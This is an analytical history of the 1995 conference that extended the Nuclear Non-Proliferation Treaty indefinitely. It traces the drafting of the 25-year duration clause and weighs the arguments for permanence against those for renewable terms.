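# The 1995 Indefinite Extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Bargaining over How Long a Treaty Should Last

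## The treaty and its 25-year clause

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. It has 190 members and is the most widely joined arms control agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*. Only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan remain outside it.

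The drafters of the NPT could not agree on how long it should last, so they left the decision to a conference of its members 25 years after entry into force. The conference met in New York from 17 April to 12 May 1995. It made the treaty permanent and adopted promises on review, disarmament and the Middle East alongside the extension. Many states without nuclear weapons came to believe that they had given up their best means of pressuring the states that have them. Drafters of an international agreement on artificial intelligence face the same choice between a permanent agreement, one that ends on a set date and one that members must renew.

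### What each side gave

The treaty divides its members into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear states. The nuclear-weapon states are those that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, namely the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Under Article I, they may not hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear state make them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear states agree not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Under Article III, they accept safeguards, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) audits their plant records and inventories to check that no nuclear material goes into weapons.

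The non-nuclear states received two things in return. Article IV affirms their right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and to share in the exchange of nuclear technology. Article VI commits every member, including the nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. NTI's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* uses the common name for this exchange, the "grand bargain".

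The bargain is lopsided. A non-nuclear state's duty begins on the day it joins, and inspectors can check it, but Article VI sets no date and lists no steps, which the drafters left out on purpose. In 1967 Mexico proposed an article naming a nuclear test ban, an end to weapons manufacture and the elimination of stockpiles as subjects for negotiation, and Burma wanted an obligation to take several such steps. The American and Soviet negotiators agreed between themselves that specific measures were undesirable, according to the U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration*, an internal history that stayed secret until 2018.

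Article VIII also bears on how long the treaty binds. It provides for a review conference five years after entry into force, and for more at five-year intervals if a majority of members ask. Their purpose is to assure that the aims of the preamble and the provisions of the treaty "are being realised" (quoted in ACRONYM, *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, 1995). A review conference can assess and complain, but Article VIII gives it no power to compel members to act. Members held four before 1995. Those of 1975 and 1985 ended with an agreed declaration, while those of 1980 and 1990 failed to produce one (Dhanapala and Rydell, *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT*, 2005). Jayantha Dhanapala, a Sri Lankan diplomat, presided over the 1995 conference.

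Article X.1, the withdrawal clause, allows a member to leave if it decides that "extraordinary events", related to the subject of the treaty, have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must give all other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice, including a statement of those events. The drafters took the formula from the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and added the notice to the Council and the statement of reasons. Romania and Brazil tried to remove the duty to give reasons, but the American delegate Samuel De Palma replied that there was nothing unreasonable in it. Bunn and Timerbaev, who had negotiated for opposing sides in Geneva, later argued that the clause's wording allows the Council and the other members to judge whether a leaving state's reasons are good enough.

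A member could always leave the NPT, though not easily. In 1967, some governments wanted an easier exit at a known date.

### How the clause arose

The Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva negotiated the treaty, with the United States and the Soviet Union as joint chairmen. They wrote the drafts and decided which amendments to accept. Neither wanted a time limit. The American draft of 17 August 1965 was to remain in force indefinitely, the Soviet draft of 24 September 1965 was of "unlimited duration", and the identical texts they both tabled on 24 August 1967 kept the Soviet phrase. This was normal practice. Thomas Graham, in *The Duration of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1989), points out that the Limited Test Ban Treaty and the 1967 treaty on a nuclear-free Latin America both had no end date, and that the Antarctic and outer space treaties have no duration clause at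 all, which lawyers take to mean unlimited duration.

Italy objected first and most persistently. In July 1967 its embassy in Washington offered three formulas for letting members leave after the first review conference. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Italian Proposal for Modification of Withdrawal Provision* (1967) shows that American officials rejected these partly because they feared that states would prepare weapons programmes while waiting to leave. In August the Italian ambassador, Egidio Ortona, complained to Secretary of State Dean Rusk that if states without nuclear weapons bound themselves for ever, they would rank politically below the states that had them. His government asked for a renewable term of 15 years. Rusk replied that the Soviet government would probably not accept less than 25.

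On 24 October 1967 Italy submitted a formal amendment to the committee. The treaty would last "X years" and then renew for further terms of the same length for every government that had not given six months' notice of leaving. The treaty would therefore have no fixed date on which it ended for everybody, but each government could leave at the end of a term without invoking its supreme interests. The Italian delegate defended the idea by warning that an "iron corset" that future generations could not adjust might burst.

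Switzerland, which had no seat on the committee, sent the chairmen a memorandum proposing that the treaty run for a definite period, after which a review conference would decide on its renewal. It argued that nuclear science was moving too fast for anyone to sign up for ever. It also argued that the nuclear-weapon states could adopt measures to limit their own arms during the first term, and that the non-nuclear states could not take responsibility for "tying their hands indefinitely" if those measures failed to come. The argument that an end date would keep the nuclear-weapon states to their side of the exchange was therefore made before the treaty existed. Unlike the Italian proposal, the Swiss one required a positive decision for the treaty to continue.

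Members of the North Atlantic alliance would be free to leave it from 1969, and West German officials feared that the NPT would bind their country for decades after the American guarantee behind it had ended. They asked for a solemn presidential declaration to address this risk. Henry Owen, the State Department's head of policy planning, expected India to want a treaty of only five years. Canada and Egypt supported unlimited duration.

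The American government was less attached to permanence than its drafts suggested. On 21 October its Geneva delegation sent Washington two alternatives, both built around a conference after 25 years:

- The conference would decide by majority vote whether members had the right to quit. The delegation saw that the Germans and Italians would not regard this as a real right, since no government could use it alone.
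- Each member would have a right of its own to quit after the conference, having heard the discussion there.

Three days later, Soviet delegates told De Palma that they personally saw some merit in deciding on extension after a suitably long time, but that any period under 25 years was not worth considering. The 25-year figure thus seems to have been the Soviet side's minimum, and nobody in the recorded exchanges derived it from an estimate of how long disarmament would take.

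On 2 December 1967 the chief American negotiator, William Foster, offered the Soviets the version that let each member quit individually. The Soviets replied in mid-January. They kept the conference and the 25 years, supplied the wording that now stands in the treaty, and cut the two sentences that gave each member a right to leave. Adrian Fisher, Foster's deputy, protested that leaving after 25 years would now depend on the will of the majority or on the existing withdrawal clause. The Soviet ambassador, Alexei Roshchin, answered that withdrawal should not appear twice in one article and that after 25 years it would not matter how anyone described it. With the committee about to reconvene, Fisher recommended accepting the Soviet clause while reserving the right to propose changes, and on 18 January 1968 the two governments submitted it in a complete draft treaty.

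Italy had wanted each state to have its own right to leave the treaty, but the clause gave the parties a collective vote instead. Italy tried again on 20 February 1968, proposing a right to withdraw every 25 years, and Spain asked for a term of 20 years instead of 25. According to the U.S. Department of State history, a Bonn spokesman welcomed the new clause but called 25 years "rather long". The clause became Article X.2 without change.

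Nearly half a century later, Roland Timerbaev, one of the Soviet drafters, called the clause "a matter of compromise" in *Oral History Interview with Roland Timerbaev* (Onderco, 2016). He had concentrated on the first three articles and wanted the rest finished quickly. He could not recall which states had pressed for the 25 years, but suggested that Mexico, Egypt and Germany had been active. Egypt seems not to have pressed for the limit, because its delegate told the committee in February 1968 that it still preferred unlimited duration and would accept the new paragraph only if it could not lead to "the termination of the treaty" after 25 years.

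### What the conference of 1995 could decide

Article X.2 called for a conference to decide whether the treaty "shall continue in force indefinitely" or be extended for "an additional fixed period or periods". Lawyers read this wording as allowing three outcomes.

Indefinite extension meant no end date and no further vote on the treaty's duration. A fixed-term extension meant one more set period, after which the treaty would end. Mohamed Shaker, an Egyptian diplomat who took part in the negotiations and wrote the standard history of them, read this option as allowing a period after which "there may not be further extensions". A contributor to the PIR Center's *Experts on the NPT Indefinite Extension* (2025) calls it a "death sentence". The clause set no minimum length for the period. Graham conceded that an extension of one week would be technically acceptable, though he thought it contrary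 to the spirit of the clause.

A rolling extension, made up of successive periods, was the least settled of the three options because the clause does not explain how one period would lead to the next. Graham imagined an unlimited series of 25-year terms, provided that the members met at the end of each to certify that the treaty was working well. Timerbaev, who favoured rolling terms in 1995, wanted each term to follow the last automatically unless a conference decided otherwise. Both arrangements fit the words "fixed periods", but a deadlocked meeting would endanger the treaty only under Graham's.

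The voting rule was also unusual. The decision required a majority of all parties to the treaty, not just of those present and voting. The treaty had 178 parties in 1995, so any option needed 90 votes, and a state that abstained or did not attend in effect voted against every proposal. All but three attended. Each state had one vote and none had a veto. More than 100 of the parties belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of mostly developing countries, which could in theory have decided the matter alone.

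Dhanapala and Rydell explain that the members met to decide how long to extend the treaty, not whether to extend it. Shaker had already concluded that the conference had no legal power to terminate the treaty. When the American representative presented the clause in Geneva in 1968, he too described a conference that would decide "how much longer the treaty should continue".

### What would happen if it decided nothing

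Article X.2 contains no rule for whether the treaty would continue or lapse if no option won the required majority, or if so many states boycotted the conference that none could.

In early December 1967, after Foster had presented the American proposal, Timerbaev asked De Palma and a colleague, Alan Neidle, what would happen if the conference deadlocked. They first replied that the chance of a deadlock was remote and that the conference would presumably keep sitting until it decided something. The American delegation then asked Washington for authority to tell the Soviets that the treaty "would continue in force indefinitely" until the conference reached a decision, since the text would specify no fixed duration. A month later the Soviets rewrote the clause, but the new wording did not settle the question either.

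By 1988, the gap had become useful to critics of the treaty. On 9 June that year, India's prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, told the UN General Assembly that the NPT "expires in 1995" and called for negotiations on a replacement that would bind the nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their weapons by 2010. India had never joined the treaty and so had no vote on extending it, but Nigeria did. In October, Nigeria's representative also spoke of the treaty as expiring in 1995 and warned that, without legally binding assurances against nuclear attack, some non-nuclear states might have "no incentive" to endorse an extension.

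Graham wrote his commentary in reply to these statements. He was general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, but he presented the argument as his own. He argued that if the conference did not meet, or met and failed to agree, the treaty would continue until a majority of its members decided otherwise. Under the text, he reasoned, the conference could choose only among ways of continuing the treaty, so the clause was not a termination clause and a failure to choose could not end the treaty. He also cited the negotiating record, including the Egyptian statement, the American explanation to the Senate in 1968 and the fact, as he saw it, that no country in the negotiations had ever argued that the treaty would end after 25 years. He added that much of the sentiment at the time was that even creating the possibility of it ending would be dangerous.

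Among the authorities, the jurist Georges Fischer came closest to contradicting Graham. In a 1971 book, he wrote that the preparatory work showed, "in spite of the ambiguity of the text", that Article X.2 let a majority end the treaty after 25 years. Graham argued in a footnote that this was compatible with his own view, because a majority could end the treaty by voting for one short fixed period. That is a generous reading of Fischer, who wrote of ending the treaty, not of extending it briefly first. Even so, Fischer was describing a deliberate choice by a majority. In the passages Graham quotes, neither Fischer nor Shaker addresses a conference that produces no majority.

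Graham's argument was probably the stronger one, but not by as much as he claimed. The question and answer of December 1967, which was still secret when he wrote, supports him, since it shows that the American side, at least, thought the treaty would continue by default. But the delegation was explaining a draft that would have let any unhappy member leave after the conference, and continuing by default is a milder rule when every member is free to leave. The wording of the clause supports both readings. "Continue in force indefinitely" suggests a treaty already running without limit, whereas an "additional" fixed period suggests that the first 25 years were also a fixed period and that something must happen to prolong them. As for the silence of the negotiators, Switzerland had proposed a treaty that would need a decision to renew it, though it did so from outside the committee and before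 the final text appeared.

Whether the treaty would lapse without a decision affected how much bargaining power states had. If it would lapse, a group of states large enough to deny every option 90 votes could threaten to bring it down and ask for concessions in return for its support, but if it would continue, the same group could only prolong the status quo. Graham said that, for states that wanted to end the regime, the view that the treaty expired could "strengthen their hand", and that others were already using the date to press for cuts in nuclear arsenals. No court ruled on the question, and the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote.

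### Why the promises stayed outside the treaty

A state willing to vote for a long extension in exchange for disarmament might have wanted to make the extension conditional, for example on the nuclear-weapon states ending nuclear tests by a certain year. Graham held that the conference had no power to do this. In his view, members had agreed in Article X.2 to let a majority decide only how long the treaty would last. Adding substantive conditions would change the treaty itself, which required the amendment procedure in Article VIII.

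Any member may propose an amendment by sending it to the three depositary governments (the American, British and Russian, which keep the treaty's official papers), and these circulate it to all members. If a third of the members ask, which in 1995 meant 60 states, the depositaries must call a conference to consider it. Approval requires a majority of all members, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every member that sat on the IAEA's Board of Governors on the day the depositaries circulated the proposal. The amendment takes effect only after a majority of members have ratified it, again including every nuclear-weapon state and every one of those Board members, and it binds only the states that have ratified it.

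The Soviet Union had insisted on the veto over amendments. In April 1967, after many non-nuclear governments protested against a special right for the nuclear powers, the United States proposed that a simple majority should be enough to amend the treaty. Roshchin replied that the treaty would lose its stability, and his delegation asked what would happen if a majority voted to permit the multilateral force, a plan for a jointly crewed NATO fleet with nuclear missiles. The August draft kept the veto and extended it to the Board members. The negotiators later added the rule that an amendment binds only those who ratify it, because Romania and Brazil had complained that a majority could otherwise impose new duties on the rest.

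This left the non-nuclear states in an awkward position. Ninety of them could set the treaty's duration over the objections of all five nuclear-weapon states, but they could not add an obligation with a deadline unless all five consented and ratified it. Dhanapala and Rydell call the amendment procedures "seemingly impossible". On Graham's reading of its powers, the conference could not make the treaty's survival depend on a test ban. The closest it could come to setting a condition was to choose rolling periods and review the record again when the first one ended.

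Any other concessions by the nuclear-weapon states would have to go in a separate text that the conference could adopt without amending the treaty. In 1995 the members therefore treated their decision on extension as legally binding, while the decisions on disarmament and a stronger review process, which they adopted with it, were politically binding. States would expect one another to honour these two decisions, but a state that failed to do so would not breach any duty under treaty law.

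## The case for making the treaty permanent

Most governments at the 1995 conference wanted indefinite extension. The United States, Russia, Britain and France had made it a major aim of their foreign policy. ACRONYM reported that the non-nuclear members of the Western and Eastern European groups ended up supporting it too, though some would not call it unconditional. Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement joined them. An unofficial count by non-governmental groups, printed in *General Debate Concludes at NPT Extension Conference* (1995), put 103 states in favour and 22 against, with the rest leaning one way or undecided. France's foreign minister, Alain Juppé, spoke for all 15 members of the European Union, including Italy and Germany, which had resisted a permanent treaty in 1967.

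China's position differed from that of the other nuclear-weapon states. Its foreign minister, Qian Qichen, opposed a single fixed term but left open both indefinite extension and successive periods of at least 25 years, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 3rd Meeting* (1995).

The supporters' central argument was older than the treaty. American officials had put it to Italy in July 1967.

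### How an end date leads states to prepare

On 5 July 1967 Robert Kranich of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency handed a talking paper to Rinaldo Petrignani, a counsellor at the Italian embassy in Washington. It answered Italy's request for a right to leave after the first review conference, which the agency treated as a proposal for a five-year treaty. The paper and Kranich's explanation of it make up a chain of four steps:

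1. The treaty forbids a non-nuclear state to make weapons, but not to get ready to make them. A member may run power reactors and stockpile plutonium. Kranich said that states would never agree to a ban on preparation and that nobody could police one.
2. Inspections do not close this gap. Safeguards can reveal that a state has diverted nuclear material to weapons, but until it does so there is nothing for inspectors to find.
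3. A government that knows when it will be free to leave can therefore do the permitted work while it is still a member, and go at the first opportunity.
4. Its rivals know this, and cannot be sure what it intends. They may conclude that they have "no alternative" but to prepare as well.

Petrignani had at first replied that safeguards would take care of the problem. After hearing Kranich out, he said he had never quite understood the "eight months pregnant" argument before, but now did. The phrase describes a state that has kept every rule but is still close to having a bomb.

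The fourth step is the most important because it does not require any government to want nuclear weapons. Each prepares because it cannot rule out that another is preparing. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) suggest that some governments did think this way. American diplomats learned in April 1968 that Pakistan would definitely not sign the treaty unless India did. That month, Australia's prime minister, John Gorton, objected to giving up the nuclear option for as long as 25 years when he could not know how his region would develop. American officials who visited Canberra soon afterwards found that staff at the Australian Atomic Energy Commission were confident they could make a weapon and wanted to be able to do so "on very short notice".

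Kranich's paper did not apply its argument to renewal, but the argument extends easily. A government that has prepared for the treaty's end has less to fear from it, and neighbours that notice the preparations have less reason to trust a renewed promise. Preparing in case the treaty lapses would therefore make it more likely to lapse. Graham argued similarly in 1989. He wrote that an end date would put members under pressure to be ready to obtain weapons immediately after it, and that a treaty that needed a positive decision to survive could reopen every quarrel of the original negotiation.

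Several speakers argued in 1995 that states would hedge if the treaty might expire. Latvia's Valdis Birkavs said that indefinite extension would discourage non-nuclear states from "hedging against the possible expiration of the Treaty", according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 10th Meeting* (1995). In a speech included in Gore and Christopher's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995), the American vice president, Al Gore, warned that regular votes on the treaty's survival would encourage states with nuclear ambitions to "hold their options in reserve". He added that states outside the treaty would hope that it would one day end.

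### An example with two neighbours

How close must the end date be before preparing becomes the better choice? This example uses invented numbers only to show how the argument works.

Two neighbours, A and B, belong to a treaty that will end on a known date unless its members renew it. Preparing to build a bomb takes six years, and the treaty permits all of that work. Building the bomb takes one more year and can start only after the treaty has lapsed. If B is fully prepared on that date and A is three years behind, A will spend three years without a bomb beside a neighbour that has one. A's government makes four assumptions:

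- Preparation costs 4 units for every year between its start and the end date.
- Each year beside a nuclear-armed B, without a bomb of its own, would cost A 100 units.
- The chance that the treaty lapses is 20 per cent.
- The chance that B is secretly preparing, and will be ready on the date, is 30 per cent.

Every year that A is behind therefore carries an expected loss of 100 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 units.

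| When A starts preparing | Spending before the end date | Expected loss from being behind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| 3 years before | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| 6 years before | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| 10 years before | 40 | 0 | 40 |

A does best by starting six years before the end date, when the time left equals the time preparation takes. Each year of waiting saves A 4 units. Until that point, waiting adds no expected loss because A can still finish in time, but each year of waiting after it adds 6 units of expected loss.

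B can make the same calculation. Suppose it notices A's new plutonium stocks and raises its estimate of the chance that A is preparing from 30 to 80 per cent. B now loses 16 units for each year it delays, so it starts preparing too. At the outset, preparing was worthwhile for either neighbour only if it put the chance that the other was preparing above 20 per cent. If the rivalry raises the chance of a lapse from 20 to 40 per cent, that threshold falls to 10 per cent.

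With a permanent treaty, assumed to have a 2 per cent chance of collapsing within six years, A would expect to lose 12 units by doing nothing and 24 by preparing, even if it were certain that B was preparing. A would therefore not prepare.

The example also shows where the argument is weak. Neighbours that trust each other enough will not prepare even if the treaty has an end date, and a state without a nuclear industry has little to prepare with. ACRONYM counted only 60 countries with nuclear facilities and programmes. The argument is strong against short terms but much weaker against long ones. A five-year treaty would fall entirely within the six-year window, so the Americans had good reason to resist the Italian request, but a 25-year treaty would run for 19 years before that window opened.

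Gore had an answer to this, at least for the nuclear-weapon states. He said that 25 years was "well within the service lifetime of a major nuclear weapons system". A government that orders a missile submarine has to guess which countries will have nuclear weapons decades later. Gore argued that rolling periods could have the same effect on such planning as deciding immediately to end the treaty.

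Members do not appear to have drifted away from the treaty as 1995 approached. Membership rose from 141 states at the 1990 review conference to 178, as Juppé told the delegates in a speech excerpted in *Opening NPT Debate Overwhelmingly Backs Indefinite Extension* (1995). But this is weak evidence of how states behave when a treaty is about to end. The conference had to choose among ways of extending the treaty, so few governments can have expected it to lapse, and most had little reason to prepare for its end.

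### What else a lapse would put at risk

The 1967 talking paper's second argument was about timing. If the treaty ended, its members would have to negotiate another, and governments could raise new issues that made agreement even harder. Given how long the first negotiation was taking, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency expected a considerable gap between the two treaties, and the new one might come too late to stop more states from acquiring nuclear weapons. The agency was right about the pace, as four and a half years passed between the first American draft and the treaty's entry into force.

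Belarus gave the best example of what could happen in such a gap. It had inherited Soviet nuclear weapons in 1991 and later joined the treaty as a non-nuclear state. Its delegate asked the conference to imagine the problems those weapons would have caused if there had been no treaty when the Soviet Union broke up, and warned that similar situations might arise again. One could arise after the members had let a treaty expire and before they had agreed on its successor.

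Supporters also argued that the nuclear-weapon states would disarm more readily if they could count on everyone else staying unarmed. The Dutch foreign minister, Hans van Mierlo, said that uncertainty about the treaty could make these states less willing to cut their arsenals further. Canada's André Ouellet credited the treaty's "stability, security and predictability" with making the existing cuts possible, and concluded that those who wanted radical disarmament should be the strongest supporters of permanence. Both speeches are in the United Nations record of 18 April. Russia's foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, went further and said that a permanent treaty would ensure "a progressive movement toward a world free of nuclear weapons" (*Russia's Kozyrev Urges Permanent Extension of NPT*, 1995).

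As evidence of progress on disarmament, Gore listed the elimination of a class of American and Russian missiles, 9,000 warheads due to come off their launchers under START I, and another 5,000 under START II, which neither side had yet ratified. But the two powers had negotiated all three agreements while the NPT's future beyond 1995 was still undecided. Although their record supports the claim that disarmament needs a treaty against the spread of weapons, it does not show that the treaty must be permanent.

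The argument from trade was more practical. Britain's foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, told the conference that a major civilian nuclear project takes several decades to earn back its investment, and that buyers and sellers therefore need to know the rules will last. Graham had already argued that trade in reactors and nuclear material could take the form it did only because the treaty gave exporters considerable assurance that they were not helping to spread weapons.

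Inspections were also at stake. A single ten-year extension would have ended the treaty in 2005. Dean Rust, who worked on the extension at the American arms control agency, later said that a country like Iran could then have done whatever it pleased, because there would have been neither a treaty nor a safeguards agreement on which to base a complaint to the Security Council. He made the argument in an interview published by ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections.

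Latin American states had bound themselves permanently under their own nuclear-free-zone treaty of 1967. If the global treaty became temporary, Argentina's foreign minister Guido di Tella said, they would be in the "paradoxical position" of having an unconditional duty in their region while the global standard weakened.

Two recent cases gave these arguments some urgency. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, a member of the treaty. In 1993 North Korea, also a member, gave notice of withdrawal and then suspended it. Hurd called the scale of the Iraqi programme a "salutary shock" and said that such dangers were a reason to strengthen the treaty's controls, not to despair of them. Klaus Kinkel, the German foreign minister, thought that a conditional extension would give governments with nuclear ambitions a pretext. These fears were reasonable,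 but neither case is an example of the process Kranich described. Both countries acted before 1995, Iraq by secretly breaking the rules while the treaty was in force and North Korea by using the withdrawal clause.

Some non-aligned states also supported making the treaty permanent, because keeping nuclear weapons out of neighbouring countries mattered more to them than a chance to punish the nuclear-weapon states. The Maldives conceded that the treaty was open to the charge of discrimination, but said that this had been just as true in 1968, and that extending it for a fixed period or periods would create uncertainty about the future. Nepal considered the disarmament promise largely unfulfilled, but still held that any doubt about the treaty's lifespan would weaken it. Paraguay, which described itself as a small, peace-loving country, regarded the treaty as an assurance of its own security,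 according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 13th Meeting* (1995).

### Objections and replies

Indonesia's ambassador, Izhar Ibrahim, objected that permanence would reward the five nuclear-weapon states by letting them keep their arsenals while everyone else remained barred forever. He said this would "ratify inequality in international relations". Zambia's delegate objected on practical grounds that an unconditional extension would leave the nuclear-weapon states with no incentive to negotiate in good faith.

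Supporters usually replied that permanence would bind both sides. Gore said that the duty to pursue disarmament would also become permanent. Spain's Javier Solana responded directly to the concern about lost leverage, saying that the best route to disarmament was to keep Article VI in force indefinitely. Ouellet said of the treaty, the only multilateral one containing a legal commitment to disarm, "Without it, we have nothing." This is true, but it does not answer Zambia's point, because making a duty permanent does not make it more urgent if it has no deadline.

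Supporters argued more convincingly that the threat would hurt the states making it. If the treaty collapsed, the nuclear-weapon states would still have their arsenals, while the non-nuclear states would have to worry about their neighbours. Van Mierlo told the non-nuclear states that they would be the ones to suffer. ACRONYM found the same unease among these states, many of which both wanted and feared the power to bring down the treaty. But Rust admitted that there was "something to this argument" about pressure, since the treaty's collapse would also threaten the dominance of the five nuclear-weapon states.

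Others feared that a permanent treaty could not adapt to a changing world. Gore replied that the treaty was reviewed every five years and could be amended. The reviews were a fair answer, but the amendment procedure was not, because some states could veto any amendment.

The withdrawal clause is a separate problem, because it lets members leave even a permanent treaty. The American political scientist Richard Rosecrance described the danger in a May 1968 study for the State Department, shortly before the treaty opened for signature. A member could legally stockpile the material for a bomb, test the implosion technique with ordinary explosives and build nuclear engines for warships. It could then withdraw and have a weapon soon afterwards. Rosecrance called this condition "nuclear pregnancy" and, according to the National Security Archive's summary, did not expect the treaty to solve the problem.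 He thought the United States could best protect itself by keeping its forces and political presence overseas, so that countries such as Japan and Australia would not feel driven to arm.

American officials had already drawn a distinction that answers part of this. The agency told Italy that members should regard their obligations as serious and set them aside only for a threat to their supreme interests. Graham saw the clause as a reason to accept permanence, since it gave a way out to a government that feared an unforeseeable future. Withdrawal and expiry also differ in timing, which neither the agency nor Graham stressed. Expiry frees every state on the same known date, which gives each a reason to start preparing early, whereas a withdrawal frees one state at a time its rivals cannot predict and leaves the rest bound.

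Permanence therefore gives states less reason to prepare, though they still have the means to do so. The United States did not always apply this reasoning to itself. In the test-ban negotiations it had proposed a special right to withdraw after ten years, but Gore told the conference that President Clinton had dropped the idea.

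## The case for a renewable term

Most of the states that opposed indefinite extension wanted the treaty to continue, but with a future date on which the nuclear-weapon states would need their support again. The group of non-aligned and other states explained why in a January working paper, Indonesia's *Prorogation du Traité sur la non-prolifération des armes nucléaires* (1995). The group described the NPT as the only multilateral disarmament treaty with a set duration, and said the time limit reflected the members' wish to see the treaty's aims achieved and its provisions, particularly Article VI, carried out.

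That account gives the clause's drafters too much credit. Switzerland had argued for a time limit on these grounds, but Italy mainly wanted a way out of the treaty, and 25 years was the shortest period the Soviet side would consider. The clause could still serve a purpose its drafters did not have in mind.

### The leverage argument

George Bunn (1994) gave one of the fullest statements of the argument, although he wanted a long extension himself. He had been the first general counsel of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In his account, the non-nuclear states had no means of enforcing Article VI except the extension vote, which gave them real bargaining power over the nuclear-weapon states for the first time since they had joined. He listed what they might obtain for their votes:

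- an end to the production of plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons
- an end to nuclear testing
- further cuts in nuclear arsenals
- stronger promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states, and to help them if anyone else did

The non-aligned states would give up most of this power by voting for indefinite extension. Bunn asked why they should trust the nuclear-weapon states to keep disarming without the threat of a "no" vote. Judging by the record, they had little reason to. When Article VI came into force in 1970, a test ban and a halt to production of weapons material were already at the top of the Geneva agenda, but the United States did not propose them again until 1993. Even if Russia and the United States carried out START I and START II in full, each would have more warheads on its long-range missiles than it had in 1970.

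Malaysia's delegate made a similar comparison on the day the conference decided, according to the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995). He said that the two largest arsenals held 40,000 warheads, up from 38,700 in 1970, and that the arsenals of the other three nuclear-weapon states had grown from 400 to almost 1,200. His figures leave out the much higher peak of the 1980s, from which the two largest arsenals were already falling. But they support his narrower point that the world had no fewer nuclear weapons after 25 years of Article VI.

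Nigeria's ambassador, Ibrahim Gambari, told the same meeting that permanence without a timetable for disarmament "removes the urge speedily to pursue negotiations". Adolfo Taylhardat led Venezuela's delegation until he resigned near the end of the conference. Two days before the decision, he told Welsh (1995), in *Delegate Perspectives on the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference*, that the mobilisation around this first extension conference proved that such meetings mattered, and that he regretted there would be no more of them.

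Some states also wanted a renewable term for their own security. According to Bunn, well over two-thirds of the members had no ally with nuclear weapons. He asked why they should give up the bomb forever unless everyone who might threaten them did the same or somebody credibly promised to defend them. Egypt, whose neighbour Israel had uninspected nuclear facilities, told the conference that a treaty should be universal before it was made indefinite. A renewable term would let such states reconsider if their region became more dangerous.

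Bunn also argued that the treaty depended on broad consent. If indefinite extension passed by a narrow majority, the losers "might go home mad" and even withdraw. He recommended a renewable term as a compromise if support for indefinite extension was not overwhelming by the start of 1995.

Jayantha Dhanapala, the president of the conference, later admitted that he too had preferred a rolling extension that renewed automatically. *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension* (Rauf and Johnson 1995) reports that he did not openly favour any option at the time. His preference shows that the idea appealed to people committed to the treaty's survival as well as to governments with a grievance.

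### Five designs

The advocates of a limited term did not agree on what should happen when it ran out.

Bunn and another American lawyer, Charles Van Doren, worked out the first design in studies published in 1991 and 1992. They started from the wording of Article X.2, which allows extension for a fixed "period or periods". Two 25-year periods with no decision between them are the same as one 50-year period, so "periods" would be redundant unless it meant something more. They concluded from the negotiating history that the drafters had taken the idea of successive periods from Italy's 1967 proposal. In Bunn's reading, the drafters had replaced that proposal's individual right to leave with a form of "group withdrawal", in which a majority could end the treaty for everyone. The 1995 conference could therefore authorise a series of 25-year periods, each following the last automatically unless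 a majority at a later conference voted to stop.

South Africa also considered rolling periods, though its early variant seems to have required a positive vote before each new period could begin, and it later dropped the idea. Peter Goosen, one of its diplomats, told Welsh that his government had studied what each option would mean for South Africa, for other countries and for the treaty. South Africa had dismantled its own nuclear weapons and felt safer as a result. It concluded that it could not accept conditions on the extension that might end the treaty if the nuclear-weapon states failed to meet them.

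Venezuela proposed extending the treaty for another 25 years, then holding a second extension conference where the parties would face the same choice again. Taylhardat described his idea as a middle course between unconditional permanence and a short or conditional extension. Nigeria at first preferred a single short term, after which the treaty would end.

Indonesia and ten other states submitted the last design, draft decision L.3, on 5 May 1995. It provided for 25-year periods that would follow one another automatically unless a majority of the members decided otherwise. Three more states joined later. The 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Final Document, Part II* (1995) lists Iran, Jordan, Malaysia, Thailand and Zimbabwe among the sponsors, along with Nigeria, which had given up its proposal for a single term. L.3 works almost the same way as Bunn and Van Doren's design. Malaysia's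 delegate said that it would "in effect" have extended the treaty indefinitely while giving members a legal basis for judging how the nuclear-weapon states performed.

| Design | What happens when a term ends | If members decide nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bunn and Van Doren | A new 25-year period begins unless a majority votes to stop | The treaty continues |
| South Africa's early variant | A new period begins only if a majority votes for it | The treaty lapses |
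| Venezuela | A second extension conference chooses again | Unclear, as in 1995; the treaty may lapse |
| Nigeria's first preference | The treaty ends | The treaty lapses |
| Indonesia's draft (L.3) | A new 25-year period begins unless a majority decides otherwise | The treaty continues |

The default rule makes a large difference even when the required majority is the same. Suppose a conference meets in 2020 with 178 members: 70 want the treaty to continue, 60 want it to end, and 48 abstain or are absent. Neither side has the necessary 90 votes. The treaty continues under L.3, which in effect counts the 48 as supporters, but lapses under the early South African variant, which in effect counts them as opponents.

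The bargaining also differs, because under the South African variant a hesitant government can ask for something in return for its vote, whereas under L.3 it helps the nuclear-weapon states by doing nothing. Bunn seems too hopeful in believing that automatic renewal would still give the non-nuclear states "considerable leverage". Most of these states needed the treaty for their own security, so a majority for ending it was unlikely, and the nuclear-weapon states would have known that. Sixty votes to end the treaty would have embarrassed them but would not have forced them to make concessions.

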